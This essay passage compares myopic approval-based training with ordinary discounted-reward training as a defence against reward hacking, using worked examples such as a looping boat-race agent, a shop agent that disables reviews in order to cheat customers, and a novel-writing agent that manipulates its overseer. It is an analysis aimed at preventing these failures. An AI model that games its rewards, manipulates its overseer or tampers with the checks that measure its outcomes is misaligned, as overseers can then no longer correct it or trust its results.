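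Critics of myopic training argue that it puts too heavy a burden on the overseer, who may easily see who won a game of Go but find it extremely hard to judge every move at a champion's level. With ordinary training, an overseer who can't tell whether sending an email was a good idea can wait for the reply. Critics also cite the earlier result that any approval function has a matching reward function with the same best policy at a positive γ. They argue that a short horizon can't be what makes a policy safe if ordinary training can produce the same policy.

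Defenders, including Shah, accept that myopic training needn't lead to short-sighted thinking. They argue that it makes an overseer's mistakes less harmful. A small error in a reward can make an extreme plan the best one, because training searches for long sequences of actions that exploit the error. A small error in approval is more likely to get one bad action approved. In a well-known boat-racing game, a program circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a person approving each move would have refused to let it circle. The equivalence doesn't answer this argument, because it converts approval that someone has already worked out into a reward, while rewards written from scratch contain different mistakes.

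The critics' strongest reply is that an overseer may be manipulated by predicting what a program will do later. For example, a program might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the later ones, which may expose her to the propaganda. If she can't predict in that much detail, she may also be unable to approve the detailed early steps of a useful project, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket.

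One compromise is to let the overseer watch a whole episode and then approve or reject each action. This makes her job easier, but if the program has won her over by the end, she may approve every step of the manipulation. In the loan experiment, the hack returned when approval was based on results, which supports this objection.

The MONA experiments don't test the novel example, because their overseers were fixed models and formulas, and overseeing the tasks never required imagining a persuasive plan. The experiments support the defenders on tasks where an overseer can judge a step without forecasting its consequences in detail. The critics' case is strongest on whether such judgements would be enough to train a system more capable than its overseer, which is still an open question.

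### A lower discount as a deterrent

A less drastic idea is to lower γ but keep it above 0. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* suggests that this may discourage reward hacking in programs that trace nerve fibres. The programs earn a reward at each step for following the local direction of the fibres. Some turn round inside the brain's white matter instead of finishing, because a longer path collects more reward. They earn less while turning, and with a low γ, the later rewards may count for too little to make up for that loss.

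Suppose finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. Turning round takes three steps that earn 0.1 each, and every step after that earns 1. Turning is then worth

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)+\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma},$$

which exceeds 1 if γ is above about 0.65. At γ = 0.5, turning is worth about 0.43 and the program should finish. At 0.85 it is worth 4.35 and the program should turn round. The paper's search usually selected values between 0.5 and 0.85, so in this example only the lower part of that range would prevent looping.

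The paper offers the deterrent as a hypothesis but doesn't test it. The search may have selected low values for other reasons, such as its wider range, which allowed γ to go down to 0.5, while an earlier study stopped at 0.85. That study suggested that a higher γ generally gave more valid connections.

The paper also recommends the more direct remedy of rewarding programs for connecting two plausible regions of the brain. That reward would come at the end of the path. With a γ of 0.85, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at less than one ten-millionth of its value, so a program trained that way could hardly learn from it. A developer who lowered γ to prevent looping would probably have to raise it again after correcting the reward.

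### "Raise γ and the system will value its reputation"

Patience helps firms keep their promises in relational contracts, but training a program with a high γ doesn't necessarily make it value its reputation. The example of a simulated shop shows why.

The shop's program earns a reward of 1 per step for honest service. If it cheats a customer, it earns 3 once, and then a bad review drives all the customers away. It can also disable the reviews, which takes one step and loses 1 unit of reward, and then earn 3 per step forever by cheating.

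| Strategy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve honestly | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Cheat once and lose the customers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Disable the reviews, then cheat | −1 | 2 | 26 | 296 |

Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.99 changes the best policy from cheating once to disabling the reviews. Honest service is never the best policy. A high γ gives more weight to every later reward, including those from a multi-step hack, as the camera experiment also showed.

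If the program can't disable the reviews, honest service is the best policy when γ is above 2/3. So training with a high γ can produce honest behaviour, provided that cheating reduces the program's later rewards during training and the program can't interfere with the mechanism that reduces them. If every training episode ended after one sale, cheating would be the best policy at any γ.

Even then, the program may have learned to be honest only where customers leave reviews, whereas a firm can work out how breaking a promise in a new market would affect its other business.

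### "Set γ to 0 and it will be indifferent to the future"

With γ at 0, the shop's program has no incentive to carry out the multi-step hack of disabling the reviews, since that loses 1 immediately and the later gains don't count. But it cheats the first customer, because it has no incentive to keep customers either.

Based on her estimate of the harm, an overseer can correct this by subtracting 5 from the reward for either cheating or disabling the reviews. At γ = 0, honest service then earns 1, cheating earns −2 and disabling the reviews earns −6. The program learns to serve customers honestly. An observer who saw it turn down a gain of 3 from cheating might conclude that it was protecting its reputation.

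A policy can also look ahead without such correction from an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a policy to a language model, which learns to predict one word at a time but can write a coherent paragraph because it imitates people who planned theirs. Selection between copies of a program can also favour patience even when γ is 0, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. A developer who needs a program to ignore the future therefore has to test the finished policy, including in situations where it could give up something now to gain control over a later reward.

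### Which outcomes count and who judges them

An employer and a developer both have to decide which later outcomes should count and who should judge them, although neither a high nor a low discount factor carries over from one field to the other as a remedy for gaming. Farquhar and colleagues list options for approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, that address both decisions.

| Basis for approving an action | Main weakness |
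|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | The agent can use only plans that she could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | She may reject good plans that she doesn't understand |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | It may forecast a high reward without revealing that the plan is a hack |
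| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | It can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the real task and the overseer uses the reward | The method is the same as ordinary training |

Deferred pay is closest to the last row, because the real outcome determines the bonus. An employer can rely on deferred pay when an auditor whom the manager can't influence measures the outcome. Similarly, a developer can safely train a program on later outcomes if the program can't tamper with whatever measures them. If it can, judging the plan in advance is safer, even though a forecast is usually less accurate than a result.

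The forecaster also needs incentives. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who delegates to a prediction market has a principal-agent problem with the predictor. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal of nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and paying them for accuracy would then encourage the hack. A long contract for the forecaster can complement myopic training for the program, but only if her pay depends on an outcome that the program can't corrupt.

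The brand could apply this to the returned goods. If they go to a warehouse that the marketing agent doesn't control, the brand can wait a month, count them, and use the count to set a commission or train the agent. If the agent also handles refund requests, it could delay them until the month is over. In that case, the brand should have each campaign judged before it runs by someone who doesn't depend on the agent's sales.
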